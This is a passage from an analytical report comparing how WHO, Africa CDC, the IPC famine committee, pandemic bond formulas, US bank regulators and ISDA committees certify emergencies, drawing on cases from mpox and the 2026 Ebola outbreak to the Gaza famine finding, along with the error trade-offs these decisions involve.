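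The higher level, a pandemic emergency, has few consequences of its own so far, because nearly every clause that mentions it applies to any PHEIC. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty adopted in May 2025, would change that. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their output of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. This scheme depends on an annex that governments still had to negotiate when they adopted the agreement. If it takes effect, the Director-General can expect much more pressure over when to declare a pandemic emergency.

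Some critics had wanted a lower level instead, to give early warning of outbreaks that do not qualify as a PHEIC, but the amendments do not include one.

### July 2022: a divided committee

Mpox had circulated for decades in parts of Africa before it began spreading in Europe and the Americas in the spring of 2022, mostly among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee met in June and advised that this was not yet a PHEIC. It met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus. Tedros said afterwards that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. He declared the emergency on 23 July, by which time 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths.

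WHO published both sides of the argument. The members in favour thought the outbreak met all three parts of the definition and expected more waves of infection. Those against pointed out that WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June, that most cases were in one group that targeted measures could reach, and that few patients became severely ill. They also worried that a declaration might increase stigma. That concern is reasonable, but the definition covers only the event, not the effects of declaring an emergency.

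Tedros reviewed the factors he was required to consider, including the committee's lack of consensus. He concluded that the virus had spread rapidly through new modes of transmission "about which we understand too little", and that the outbreak met the criteria.

The regulations clearly allowed Tedros to declare an emergency in 2022 without the committee's backing, since the committee only advises. But this broke with custom, because Directors-General had until then followed their committees. When members split over the new coronavirus in January 2020, Tedros waited a week, until they agreed. In 2022 he treated the split as a reason to decide for himself, although members were nine to six against a declaration and a majority vote would have prevented it.

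### May 2026: a declaration before any committee

The DRC declared an outbreak of Ebola disease on 15 May 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Ebola virus but has no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May, Tedros declared a PHEIC, but not a pandemic emergency.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the Director-General's reasons under each part of the definition. Ituri province in the DRC had reported only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, but also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. Two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had tested positive within 24 hours in Kampala, Uganda. At least four health workers had died with symptoms suggesting haemorrhagic fever. WHO inferred that the outbreak could be much larger than reported. The region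 also had armed conflict and a very mobile population.

Tedros declared the PHEIC before the Emergency Committee had met, although some press reports credited the committee with the declaration. WHO (2026) confirmed on 20 May that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee. Tedros said he had consulted the health ministers of both countries and that the situation needed urgent action. He had given a similar explanation the day before to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, telling delegates that he "did not do this lightly" (WHO, 2026).

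The committee met on 19 May, and its advice "aligned with" both of the Director-General's findings, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). He issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

Acting quickly led to at least one mistake. WHO's original statement included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital of the DRC, more than a thousand kilometres from Ituri. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The evidence for declaring an emergency was strong without the Kinshasa case, but when the evidence is weaker, a similar error could determine whether WHO declares one.

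### Did the regulations allow it?

Tedros relied on Article 12(2), which covers cases where he and the affected states agree. It requires him to seek the committee's views on "appropriate temporary recommendations", but does not mention asking whether an emergency exists. Under Article 12(3), he puts that question to the committee if he and the states do not agree within 48 hours. Separate rules for agreement and disagreement would have little point if he always had to ask the committee first. Article 48 also provides for the committee to give its views when the Director-General requests them. Völkerrechtsblog gives the same interpretation of the procedure and treats the declaration as properly grounded.

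The best argument against the Director-General's decision is that Article 12(4) requires him to consider the committee's advice when he determines whether an event is a PHEIC, with no exception for cases where the state agrees. He had no committee advice on 17 May. Article 12(2) also calls the finding he takes to the affected state "preliminary", which could mean that the final one must wait for the committee. WHO's statement lists the state's information, the science and the risks among the matters he considered, but not the committee's advice.

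The first reading is more convincing. A duty to consider advice can sensibly mean any advice the Director-General has received, while the stricter reading leaves the rule about agreement with almost no effect. But the drafting is poor, and no court is likely to clarify it, because disputes between a government and WHO over how to interpret the regulations go to the World Health Assembly.

WHO did wait for the committee to meet before issuing formal temporary recommendations, as required. Its statement of 17 May contained only "WHO advice". The Director-General must also consult the committee before ending an emergency but, on this reading, can declare one without it if the affected states agree.

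The committee is therefore less central than its public image suggests. WHO need not ask it whether an emergency exists when the affected states agree that one does, and its advice is never binding. Its agreement on 19 May is also weaker evidence than the same advice would have been on 16 May, because the members were reviewing a public decision by the person who had appointed them, and a "no" would have embarrassed WHO in the middle of a crisis. They may well have agreed without that pressure, since the DRC had 30 confirmed cases by then. The committee could not have ended the emergency, so its agreement was not confirmation in the sense of the German or South African rules.

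Tedros gained two days by declaring the emergency before the committee met. It is hard to tell whether those days mattered, or whether he could have convened the committee sooner, since the regulations allow it to meet by video or email. The precedent may matter more, because a later Director-General could use the same route for a much weaker case, provided the affected government agreed.

### The later meetings

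The committee met again on 18 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Tedros accepted the committee's advice that the epidemic was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. He issued new recommendations on 24 August.

After another meeting on 17 November, he kept the PHEIC in force, and WHO updated its recommendations on 25 November. By then, according to Tribune Online, the DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and over 5,900 deaths. Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports that cases and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, the largest on record.

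The emergency was clearly real, but certifying it quickly did not contain the epidemic. The worst problems were that the virus had been spreading for some time before anyone detected it, and that fighting and shortages of staff and supplies then held up the response. WHO verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the six months after the declaration.

### Do the committees apply the definition consistently?

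Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, examined 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks, including influenza, polio, Zika and Covid-19. For each statement, they recorded which parts of the definition the committee cited for or against a PHEIC and how it worded its explanation. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. They recommended standard guidance on what each criterion means.

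A 2025 analysis of 101 statements also found that the criteria were applied inconsistently. The two studies are not fully independent, because they draw on the same series of public statements.

In June 2019, for example, the committee on an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread internationally, but advised against a PHEIC because formal recommendations would not improve the response. Beyond those two conditions, the definition requires only that an event potentially need a coordinated response. The committee in effect replaced this requirement with a test of whether a declaration would help. That may be a sensible test, but a government reading the regulations would not know that it could decide whether a PHEIC is declared.

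These studies show that the published reasons are inconsistent, but they do not show that the decisions were wrong. The regulations require only a brief summary of each meeting, so a vague statement may follow a careful discussion. Two committees can also describe similar reasoning in different words.

WHO's case for discretion rests largely on uncertainty. In its May 2026 statement, WHO acknowledged that nobody knew the true number of infections, but argued from indirect signs that the outbreak was probably much larger than it looked. Eight cases had been confirmed in Ituri and two in Kampala, so a rule based on confirmed cases might well have led WHO to wait. Such a rule would also miss the most cases where laboratories are weakest. Nor could a single number work for every disease, since ten cases of Ebola in two countries are alarming and ten cases of seasonal influenza are not.

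This is a good argument against a formula, but it does not justify unexplained decisions. A committee can weigh the evidence freely and still state which part of the definition it thinks an outbreak fails to meet. WHO's 2026 statement on Ebola went through the definition part by part, although it dealt with the need for a coordinated response in one sentence. When governments adopted the 2024 amendments, they also asked WHO to develop a risk-assessment approach for these decisions and review it with them regularly. If WHO publishes and follows that approach, outsiders will be able to compare its decisions more easily.

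### Africa CDC: a second certifier

WHO is no longer the only body that can declare an international health emergency in Africa. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of continental security". The European Union created a similar power in 2022.

WHO's African office opposed giving Africa CDC the power to declare emergencies. It warned that separate declarations could isolate African countries and cause confusion about the response, Health Policy Watch reported. The African Union's executive council approved the change anyway, according to Devex's *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence*.

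Africa CDC first declared a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, over mpox. Think Global Health reported that Africa CDC's director general, Jean Kaseya, hoped to let Africa lead its own response and to avoid a repeat of the Covid-19 pandemic, when richer countries put themselves first in line for vaccines. WHO declared a PHEIC over mpox the next day.

In May 2026 WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency before Africa CDC did. According to Africa CDC's *Ebola Response*, Kaseya consulted the chair of the African Union Commission and Tedros, then asked the chair of Africa CDC's expert group to convene it urgently. He declared the emergency on the group's recommendation on Monday 18 May, the date given in Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security*. Africa CDC took expert advice before declaring and still finished only a day after WHO,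 which suggests that consulting a committee need not take long.

WHO and Africa CDC cannot overrule each other. WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, but Africa CDC kept its own in force until January 2026, so African health ministers had two different official answers for about four months. Both could have been right, because a disease may still threaten much of one continent after the risk to the rest of the world has fallen. But a donor that wanted to stop paying could cite WHO's decision, while a government appealing for money could cite Africa CDC's.

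Having two certifiers makes a missed alarm less likely, since either can raise one and a body that stays silent has to explain why, but it also makes false alarms more likely. The protection against missed alarms is limited because both bodies depend heavily on the same health ministries for information, so a government that hides an outbreak could mislead both. The two bodies declared emergencies over mpox and Ebola within a day of each other, so there is no record of which one governments and donors would follow if one declared and the other refused.

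## How do famine panels, bond formulas and bank regulators certify a crisis?

WHO's definition of a health emergency contains no numbers, while the definition of famine that aid agencies use has three. A set of World Bank bonds had so many that a contractor could calculate whether a pandemic qualified. American bank regulators have no numerical criteria and depend on three institutions agreeing. Traders who insure against a borrower's default let a committee drawn from their own firms decide whether one has occurred.

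### Famine: three thresholds and a review committee

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) began in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it. It grades the food situation in an area from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). According to the IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it crosses three thresholds:

- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
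- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Analysts seldom have good figures for all three famine thresholds, especially in a war. The rules therefore allow a finding of famine "with reasonable evidence" if an area has clearly crossed two thresholds and has probably crossed the third. A finding "with solid evidence" requires clear evidence on all three.

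A working group in the country does the first analysis. The IPC's central office convenes the Famine Review Committee if the group finds famine or cannot agree, or if the office or a partner organisation is worried. The committee is a small group of outside experts, mostly academics, who check the analysis and decide whether a famine classification is plausible. The office chooses the members for each review. They must have had no part in the analysis, but the office's staff chair the committee and write up its work.

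The IPC says it classifies famines and leaves governments and international agencies to declare them. In practice its committee certifies them, because those agencies wait for the committee's finding and then repeat it. The IPC has been cautious, confirming only four famines in the 15 years to October 2024: one in Somalia, two in South Sudan and one in Sudan.

### Gaza, August 2025

The IPC Famine Review Committee had reviewed Gaza four times since December 2023 without finding famine. On 29 July 2025 the IPC issued an alert. A team from several agencies then analysed the data for six days but could not decide whether deaths in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, had reached the famine threshold. The IPC's office activated the committee on 4 August. The committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published 18 days later, found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate.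 FAO, UNICEF, WHO and WFP's *Famine confirmed for first time in Gaza* (2025) endorsed the finding the same day.

The evidence on food came mainly from telephone interviews. In July, 36 per cent of the 504 households reached in the governorate reported very severe hunger, above the 20 per cent threshold.

The evidence on malnutrition was less direct. The 30 per cent threshold applies to children's weight for their height, which nobody had been able to survey. The committee instead used measurements of children's upper arms, taken at clinics, vaccination sessions and feeding programmes. Arm measurements usually give a lower malnutrition rate, so the IPC uses a lower cut-off of 15 per cent for them. The rate in Gaza Governorate had passed that level and was doubling about every four weeks.

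A malnutrition rate above 15 per cent by arm measurement can mean either phase 4 or phase 5, and the committee has to use other evidence to choose between them. Part of that evidence was a study of surveys from the Middle East, in which the median rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm measurement. At that ratio, 15 per cent by arm measurement corresponds to 28.5 per cent by weight for height, close to the famine threshold.

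The committee had no survey of deaths covering the previous six weeks. The Gaza health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August and was recording about six a day. The committee reasoned that most such deaths happen at home or are recorded under another cause, and inferred that the true rate had passed the threshold.

Israel rejected the finding at once and published a long critique in September. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025) is the joint work of Israel's foreign ministry and COGAT, the defence agency that controls what enters Gaza. It made several technical objections:

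- The ratio between the two malnutrition measures in the region is about 1.3 rather than 1.9, which would put the famine cut-off near 23 per cent by arm measurement.
- A second survey in July found very severe hunger in only 12 per cent of households, below the threshold, and the committee gave it little weight.
- The full set of arm measurements for July averaged 12.2 per cent. The data printed in the committee's annex were not the data it had used, which on Israel's account the IPC admitted on 30 August.
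- A famine in Gaza City alone would have meant 100 to 200 deaths from malnutrition every day.

It also accused some committee members of political bias.

The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in December with *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), in which it stood by its finding. It had used the 15 per cent cut-off in every review of Gaza since the first arm measurements became available in March 2024, and in four of the five reviews it had not classified malnutrition as phase 5. It argued that the screening probably understated the problem, because many programmes left out children already under treatment and many of the children measured were receiving extra food. Datasets differed because agencies kept adding records, and the committee had asked for July's figures in two halves because the situation was changing quickly.

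The charge that the committee lowered the bar for Gaza is weak, since the lower cut-off was already in the rules. The other technical objections have more force. The committee itself says that different ways of calculating the ratio can give different answers. Printing one dataset and using another was a failure, because outsiders could not reproduce the result. The inference about deaths also goes well beyond the recorded deaths. If 100 people a day were dying from malnutrition, the ministry's count missed about 94 of them. This is possible, since the threshold includes people who die of an infection they would have survived if well fed, but nobody measured how many such deaths there were. The finding was defensible under the IPC's rules, which allow analysts to infer one threshold out of three, but it required much more judgement than comparing three measurements with their thresholds.

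A representative household survey would have settled most of the dispute. Aid organisations planned one during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. COGAT, which was among those complaining about poor data, belongs to the army that controls access to much of Gaza, so it had some influence over whether anyone could collect better data. The complaint could still be correct, but without a survey the committee had no access to the usual way of answering it.

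Lack of access also left the committee with too little evidence to classify North Gaza, though it thought conditions there were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse. Under this procedure, the hardest places to reach are the least likely to receive an official finding of famine.

The committee went beyond certifying when it recommended "maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire". Making a policy recommendation as a technical body made it easier for critics to portray its members as campaigners, although many people would agree with the recommendation and a ceasefire would have helped aid reach those who needed it.

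The finding did not require anyone to send food or open a crossing. After an October ceasefire allowed in more supplies, the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine, although the risk remained.

### How a government can delay a finding

The Korea Times (2024) explains that a country's government usually heads the IPC's working group there. This gives analysts access to official data and local staff, but it also gives a government that is causing a famine, or is embarrassed by one, a say in whether anyone reports it.

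Sudan's government used that position during the civil war that began in 2023. In June 2024 the IPC placed Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in Darfur, in phase 4. In August it announced that the camp was in famine. Reuters' *A Fatal Delay* found that the government had obstructed the IPC's work and delayed the famine finding by months.

Sudan's government halted the analysis for a time in October. *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, 2024) describes how the government then withdrew from the hunger-monitoring system altogether on 23 December, just before a report expected to show famine in five areas. The agriculture minister complained that the report lacked recent malnutrition data and said the harvest had been good. The IPC published the report the next day anyway. allAfrica reports that authorities in Myanmar and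 Yemen have also blocked or falsified data.

The IPC could publish over Sudan's objections because its central office can activate the review committee without the government's consent. This protects the finding from a government veto, but it doesn't give the committee the power to enter a camp and weigh children.

### Pandemic bonds: letting a formula decide

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 showed how slowly rich countries send money to fight an outbreak. In response, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was designed to pay out automatically. In June 2017 the World Bank (2017) launched bonds to help fund it. Investors lent the Bank money and received high interest. If a pandemic met the conditions in the contract, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the poorest countries. The facility also bought cover through swaps,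 contracts that pay out on the same conditions.

According to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*, the World Bank's safer pandemic bonds, worth $225 million, paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a standard interbank interest rate. The riskier ones, worth $95 million, paid 11.1 points above it.

The certifier was AIR Worldwide, a disaster-modelling firm. As calculation agent, it applied the contract's formula to the case and death counts in WHO's reports. The formula tested how many people had died, how many countries the disease had reached and how fast it was growing. AIR had no obvious stake in the result. It might have wanted the trigger to behave as predicted, because it had modelled the risk for investors when the Bank sold the bonds, but the contract left it little room to influence the result.

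The first large test was an Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC that killed more than 2,200 people from August 2018 to June 2020. The formula for Ebola required at least 250 deaths, and at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak met the first condition within months. But only a few infected people crossed into Uganda, so the bonds never paid, even after WHO declared the outbreak an international emergency in July 2019. The facility did send some money from a separate cash fund with looser rules.

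The Bank included the second-country test because it was selling insurance against pandemics, and spread across borders is one way to tell a pandemic from a local epidemic. A looser trigger would have paid out more often, so investors would have demanded more interest. But the DRC is about four times the size of France, and an epidemic there can kill thousands of people without reaching a border. The formula best fitted the epidemic on which the drafters had modelled the facility, which struck three small neighbouring countries.

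Covid-19 easily passed the tests for deaths and spread. The contract also required that 12 weeks pass from the start of the outbreak and that cases in the poorest countries be growing fast enough. In an early calculation, AIR found that they were not. Investors had disagreed beforehand about the result. One asset manager's own figures pointed to a payout, while another thought growth was still too slow, Gulf Times reports. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reported that growth was the last condition to be met, on 31 March 2020. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* dates AIR's formal finding to 16 April, 107 days after China's first report to WHO and 77 days after WHO declared an international emergency.

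The payout was $195.84 million. The bonds provided $132.5 million of it, from all of the riskier ones and a sixth of the safer ones, and the swaps provided the rest. According to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020), the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. By 24 April they had 35,195. The World Bank (2020) reports that the last of the money reached them by 30 September.

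The growth test was also flawed because it counted reported cases. ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* notes that many poor countries could not get enough tests to prove that they had cases. Under the formula, a country with no tests got the same result as a country with no disease. In the same report, Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm held some of the safer bonds, thought the transaction had worked well for investors but accepted that the aim of fast funding "wasn't achieved". The Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

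### Bank failures: three keys in one weekend

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects each depositor up to $250,000. It must normally deal with the bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, so people and companies with larger deposits may lose money. The systemic risk exception, which Congress created in 1991, lets the FDIC protect everyone, but only under a several-key rule:

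1. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it in writing.
2. At least two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must do the same.
3. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must determine that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would avoid or reduce the harm.

The certifiers have to predict what would happen if they did nothing. The law sets no numerical threshold for serious harm, such as a given fall in bank shares or volume of withdrawals.

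On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, after it announced losses and tried to raise capital. California's regulator closed it the next morning. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so thousands of companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. Depositors at other banks began moving their money. On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had also suffered a run. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, which allowed the FDIC to protect uninsured deposits, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that depositors at both banks could withdraw all their money on Monday.

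The procedure took about three days from the start of the run, even though it required approval from two boards and a cabinet minister. The people who had to approve it already worked together. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had supervised these banks for years and knew their accounts, so they didn't have to build a case from nothing over the weekend. *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the two regulators pooled their information and gave six grounds for their recommendations.

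GAO concluded that the decision probably helped to prevent further instability. Conditions worsened sharply right after the failures, but most measures appeared to have stabilised by the end of the month. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because the Federal Reserve announced a large new lending programme for banks on the same Sunday, and nobody can observe what would have happened with that programme alone. Some critics thought the guarantee was unnecessary, or that it taught rich depositors not to care how their bank was run. In 2018 Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size because it considered them less of a threat to the system.

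The three decision-makers were less independent than the rule suggests. The president appoints the members of the Federal Reserve's board, most of the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary, with the Senate's consent. One seat on the FDIC's board belongs to the head of a bureau within the Treasury. The Federal Reserve had also supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC had supervised Signature, so each had a reason to limit the damage from the failure of a bank it oversaw. All three would have been blamed for a wider panic, while the cost of an unnecessary guarantee would fall mostly on other banks, since the FDIC recovers such losses through a special levy. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the losses that the FDIC covered for uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion.

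These incentives all favour declaring an emergency. The main check is that GAO must review every use of the exception afterwards. Congress has since widened that review and required the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision. These requirements may make regulators more careful in ordinary times, but they are less likely to stop them from declaring an emergency on a Sunday, just before Asian markets open.

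### Credit events: a committee of interested parties

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a payment or forcing lenders to accept worse terms. The two sides have opposite interests in whether one has occurred. Until 2009 each pair settled the question for itself, so different pairs could reach different answers about the same borrower.

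Since then, regional committees set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, have decided for the whole market. At the time of the Greek debt crisis, each committee's 15 voting members were ten banks that dealt in the swaps and five investment firms. Nearly all had money at stake in the market, and some might gain or lose from a particular ruling.

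A finding needs 80 per cent of the votes, or 12 of the committee's 15. The ten dealers therefore need the support of at least two investors, and any four members can block a finding. If the committee cannot reach 80 per cent, the question goes to three outside reviewers. The committee publishes how each member voted.

In February 2012 the Greek government asked private lenders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less than half as much. It also passed a law that would let it impose the exchange on everyone if enough lenders agreed. On 24 February, traders asked the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa whether Greece had triggered the swaps by sparing the European Central Bank from the losses. The committee was also asked whether Greece's deal with some of the private lenders had triggered them. ISDA (2012) announced on 1 March that the committee had unanimously answered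 no to both questions.

Under the contract, a restructuring counted as a credit event only if it bound every holder of the debt, and so far the exchange was voluntary. Many people still found the committee's first ruling absurd, since lenders were about to lose more than half their money. On 9 March Greece used the new law to force the remaining lenders to take part. The committee ruled the same day, again unanimously, that a credit event had occurred. ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) explains that the exchange became a credit event because lenders were forced to take part.

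The ruling triggered swaps worth $3.2 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*. An auction on 19 March valued the old bonds at 21.5 per cent of their face value, so the swap sellers owed the other 78.5 per cent, or about $2.5 billion.

The dealers' two unanimous answers fit the contract's wording better than they fit critics' earlier suspicion that the dealers would find a way to avoid paying. But both questions were fairly easy once a member had read the definition, so the case is weak evidence of how the committee behaves when the wording is unclear and a large sum depends on it. The dealers also had reasons to be honest apart from the voting rules. A bank that deals in swaps usually buys about as many as it sells, so it gains little from either answer, and it needs customers to believe that the insurance will pay.

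### Comparing the four

| Certifier | Who chooses it | What it stands to gain or lose | Time taken | Does the finding bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Review Committee, Gaza 2025 | The IPC's central office | Little for the members, but donors and aid agencies fund and oversee the IPC | 18 days from activation to report | No |
| Pandemic bond formula, Covid-19 | The World Bank hired the calculation agent and agreed the formula with investors | Little for the agent, a great deal for the investors | 107 days from the first report of the disease | Yes, investors lose their money |
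| Systemic risk exception, 2023 | Mostly the president, with the Senate's consent | Blame for a panic and for poor supervision | About 3 days from the run | It permits the FDIC to protect all depositors |
| Credit-event committee, Greece 2012 | ISDA's rules, which pick dealers largely by how much they trade | Money, in either direction | 14 days from the first question, and hours after the decisive event | Yes, every contract under the rules |

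The times are not strictly comparable, because they are measured from different starting points. Gaza's would be much longer if measured from the spring, when malnutrition began to rise. Even so, the formula was the slowest of the four, although speed was the main reason for having one. The delay came from the conditions, which the drafters had fixed three years earlier, and not from AIR's calculation.

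A formula moves discretion from the decision itself to the drafting of the terms. In April 2020 nobody could sway AIR by lobbying or frightening it, not even a finance minister with a desperate case. But nobody could correct an obvious mistake either, such as counting an untested country as a healthy one. The Bank, its advisers and the investors had negotiated the terms in 2017, and the investors could decline to buy if the trigger looked too loose. Countries that might need the money had no comparable bargaining power.

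A formula can certify an emergency quickly when the emergency does not interfere with the measurement. A Caribbean insurance fund pays governments within about two weeks of a hurricane, using estimates of wind speed and damage that do not depend on a ministry's ability to count victims.

The bank rescue shows that requiring several institutions to agree need not cause delay. Voting takes less time than gathering evidence, and the regulators had gathered most of the evidence before the crisis began. If the Treasury had needed to send its own accountants into Silicon Valley Bank before agreeing, it would have missed Monday. But certifiers that share data, like WHO and Africa CDC, can all be misled by the same wrong figures. Requiring more of them to agree then protects against one institution acting for its own reasons more than against an honest mistake.

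The committee in the Greek case reached two credible findings even though its members had a stake in the answer, which complicates the principle that certifiers should have none. A precise definition, public votes and opposing interests among the members helped. The famine committee's finding was far more disputed, although its members had much less to gain. This is partly because a war raises fiercer passions than a bond exchange, and partly because the famine committee had less access to the facts. Greece had to announce its use of the new law, and American regulators could demand a bank's books, but the famine committee had to rely on whatever data aid workers could collect in a war zone.

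## How often are emergencies declared wrongly, late or not at all?

Nobody has a reliable error rate for emergency declarations. For national emergencies, the closest figure is the 13 per cent of declarations that Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed as unlawful. That doesn't show how many were mistaken, because a government can break the rules during a real emergency or follow them during an invented one. WHO has convened committees for only 12 events, which is too few to calculate a rate from, even if everyone agreed on which were real emergencies.

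The evidence is better on narrower questions, such as how often one of WHO's screening tools gives the wrong result and what happened in the best-known disputed cases. Judging that evidence is easier after working out which errors a certifier should be willing to risk.

### When is it worth declaring?

A decision about whether to declare an emergency has four possible outcomes:

| | The emergency is real | The emergency is not real |
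|---|---|---|
| **Certifier declares** | Correct alarm | False alarm, at cost F |
| **Certifier does not declare** | Missed alarm, at cost M | Correct silence |

A certifier's sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that it declares, and its specificity is the share of non-emergencies in which it does not declare one. Neither figure means much alone, because a certifier could achieve perfect sensitivity by always declaring an emergency, or perfect specificity by never declaring one.

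Suppose the certifier thinks the emergency is real with probability p. Declaring risks a false alarm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent risks a miss, so its expected cost is p × M. Declaring is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

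When the probability of an emergency is just above 10 per cent, about nine declarations in ten will be false alarms, even if the certifier was right to make them. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement if missing an emergency would be very harmful.

F and M are hard to quantify. M includes only the damage that a declaration would have prevented, so if nobody acts on declarations, M is close to zero however many people die. F includes the money and freedom lost to a needless response, and any loss of trust that makes people slower to respond next time.

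The probability required to declare an emergency also depends on what a declaration permits. If it lets a president rule by decree, a false alarm may be worse than a miss. If it is three times worse, the probability of an emergency must reach 75 per cent. A health agency that can only give advice should therefore accept much weaker evidence than a parliament deciding whether to suspend rights. The rule is also easy to abuse. A president who wants the powers can claim that a miss would be catastrophic, and if a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, a 1 per cent chance of an emergency is enough to justify a declaration.

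### Testing WHO's reporting criteria

Governments use a decision chart when reporting outbreaks to WHO. An event is reportable if it meets at least two of four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, assessed the chart as doctors assess a screening test. They took 175 past disease events from a published list, working backwards from the most recent. One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only information available when it happened. Three outside experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether the event had been serious or unusual, had spread internationally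 and had led to restrictions. If they agreed that at least two of these were true, the event counted as a real international concern.

| | Real international concern | Not an international concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Reportable under the chart** | 44 | 80 |
| **Not reportable** | 2 | 49 |

The chart flagged 44 of the 46 serious events, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, a specificity of 38 per cent. By these counts, 35.5 per cent of the flags were correct, although the paper reports 35.8 per cent.

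The chart was much better at ruling events out than at identifying serious ones. About 26 per cent of all the events were serious, compared with 35 per cent of flagged events and 4 per cent of the rest. If countries had reported every event, not just the flagged ones, WHO would have received 49 more needless reports and learned of two more serious events. Using the chart is therefore better unless missing a serious event does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless report. It might well do so, because a needless report takes up little except officials' time.

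Edelstein and colleagues agree that missing a serious event is worse than a false positive, and regard the low specificity as acceptable while countries report few events. If reports increased, they would tighten the first two questions, on seriousness and unusualness. The investigator's answer on seriousness matched the experts' verdict only 49.7 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Agreement was 58.3 per cent on unusualness, 81.1 per cent on international spread and 96 per cent on travel or trade restrictions. The low agreement on the first two questions is discouraging for WHO's definition of an international emergency, which depends heavily on the word "extraordinary".

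The study tested reporting to WHO, not WHO's decision to declare an emergency, so the 95.6 per cent figure does not show what share of real emergencies the Director-General or his committees catch. A declaration has much more serious consequences than a report, so whoever makes it should be more selective.

The experts also judged in hindsight, so if a country reported an outbreak early and stopped it at the border, they could well have classed it as a false positive. The investigator had no minister to answer to, so real reporting offices may miss more.

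### H1N1 in 2009: was it a false alarm?

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) appeared in North America. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) records the first weeks. Mexico's surveillance systems detected an unusual number of flu-like illnesses on 18 March, and the United States reported two infected children in California on 18 April. WHO's Emergency Committee first met on 25 April, and that day the Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). In June she raised the alert to phase 6, the top of a separate scale for influenza pandemics.

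Most people who caught the virus did not need hospital treatment. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some claimed it had rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers, since declaring phase 6 would activate some advance contracts.

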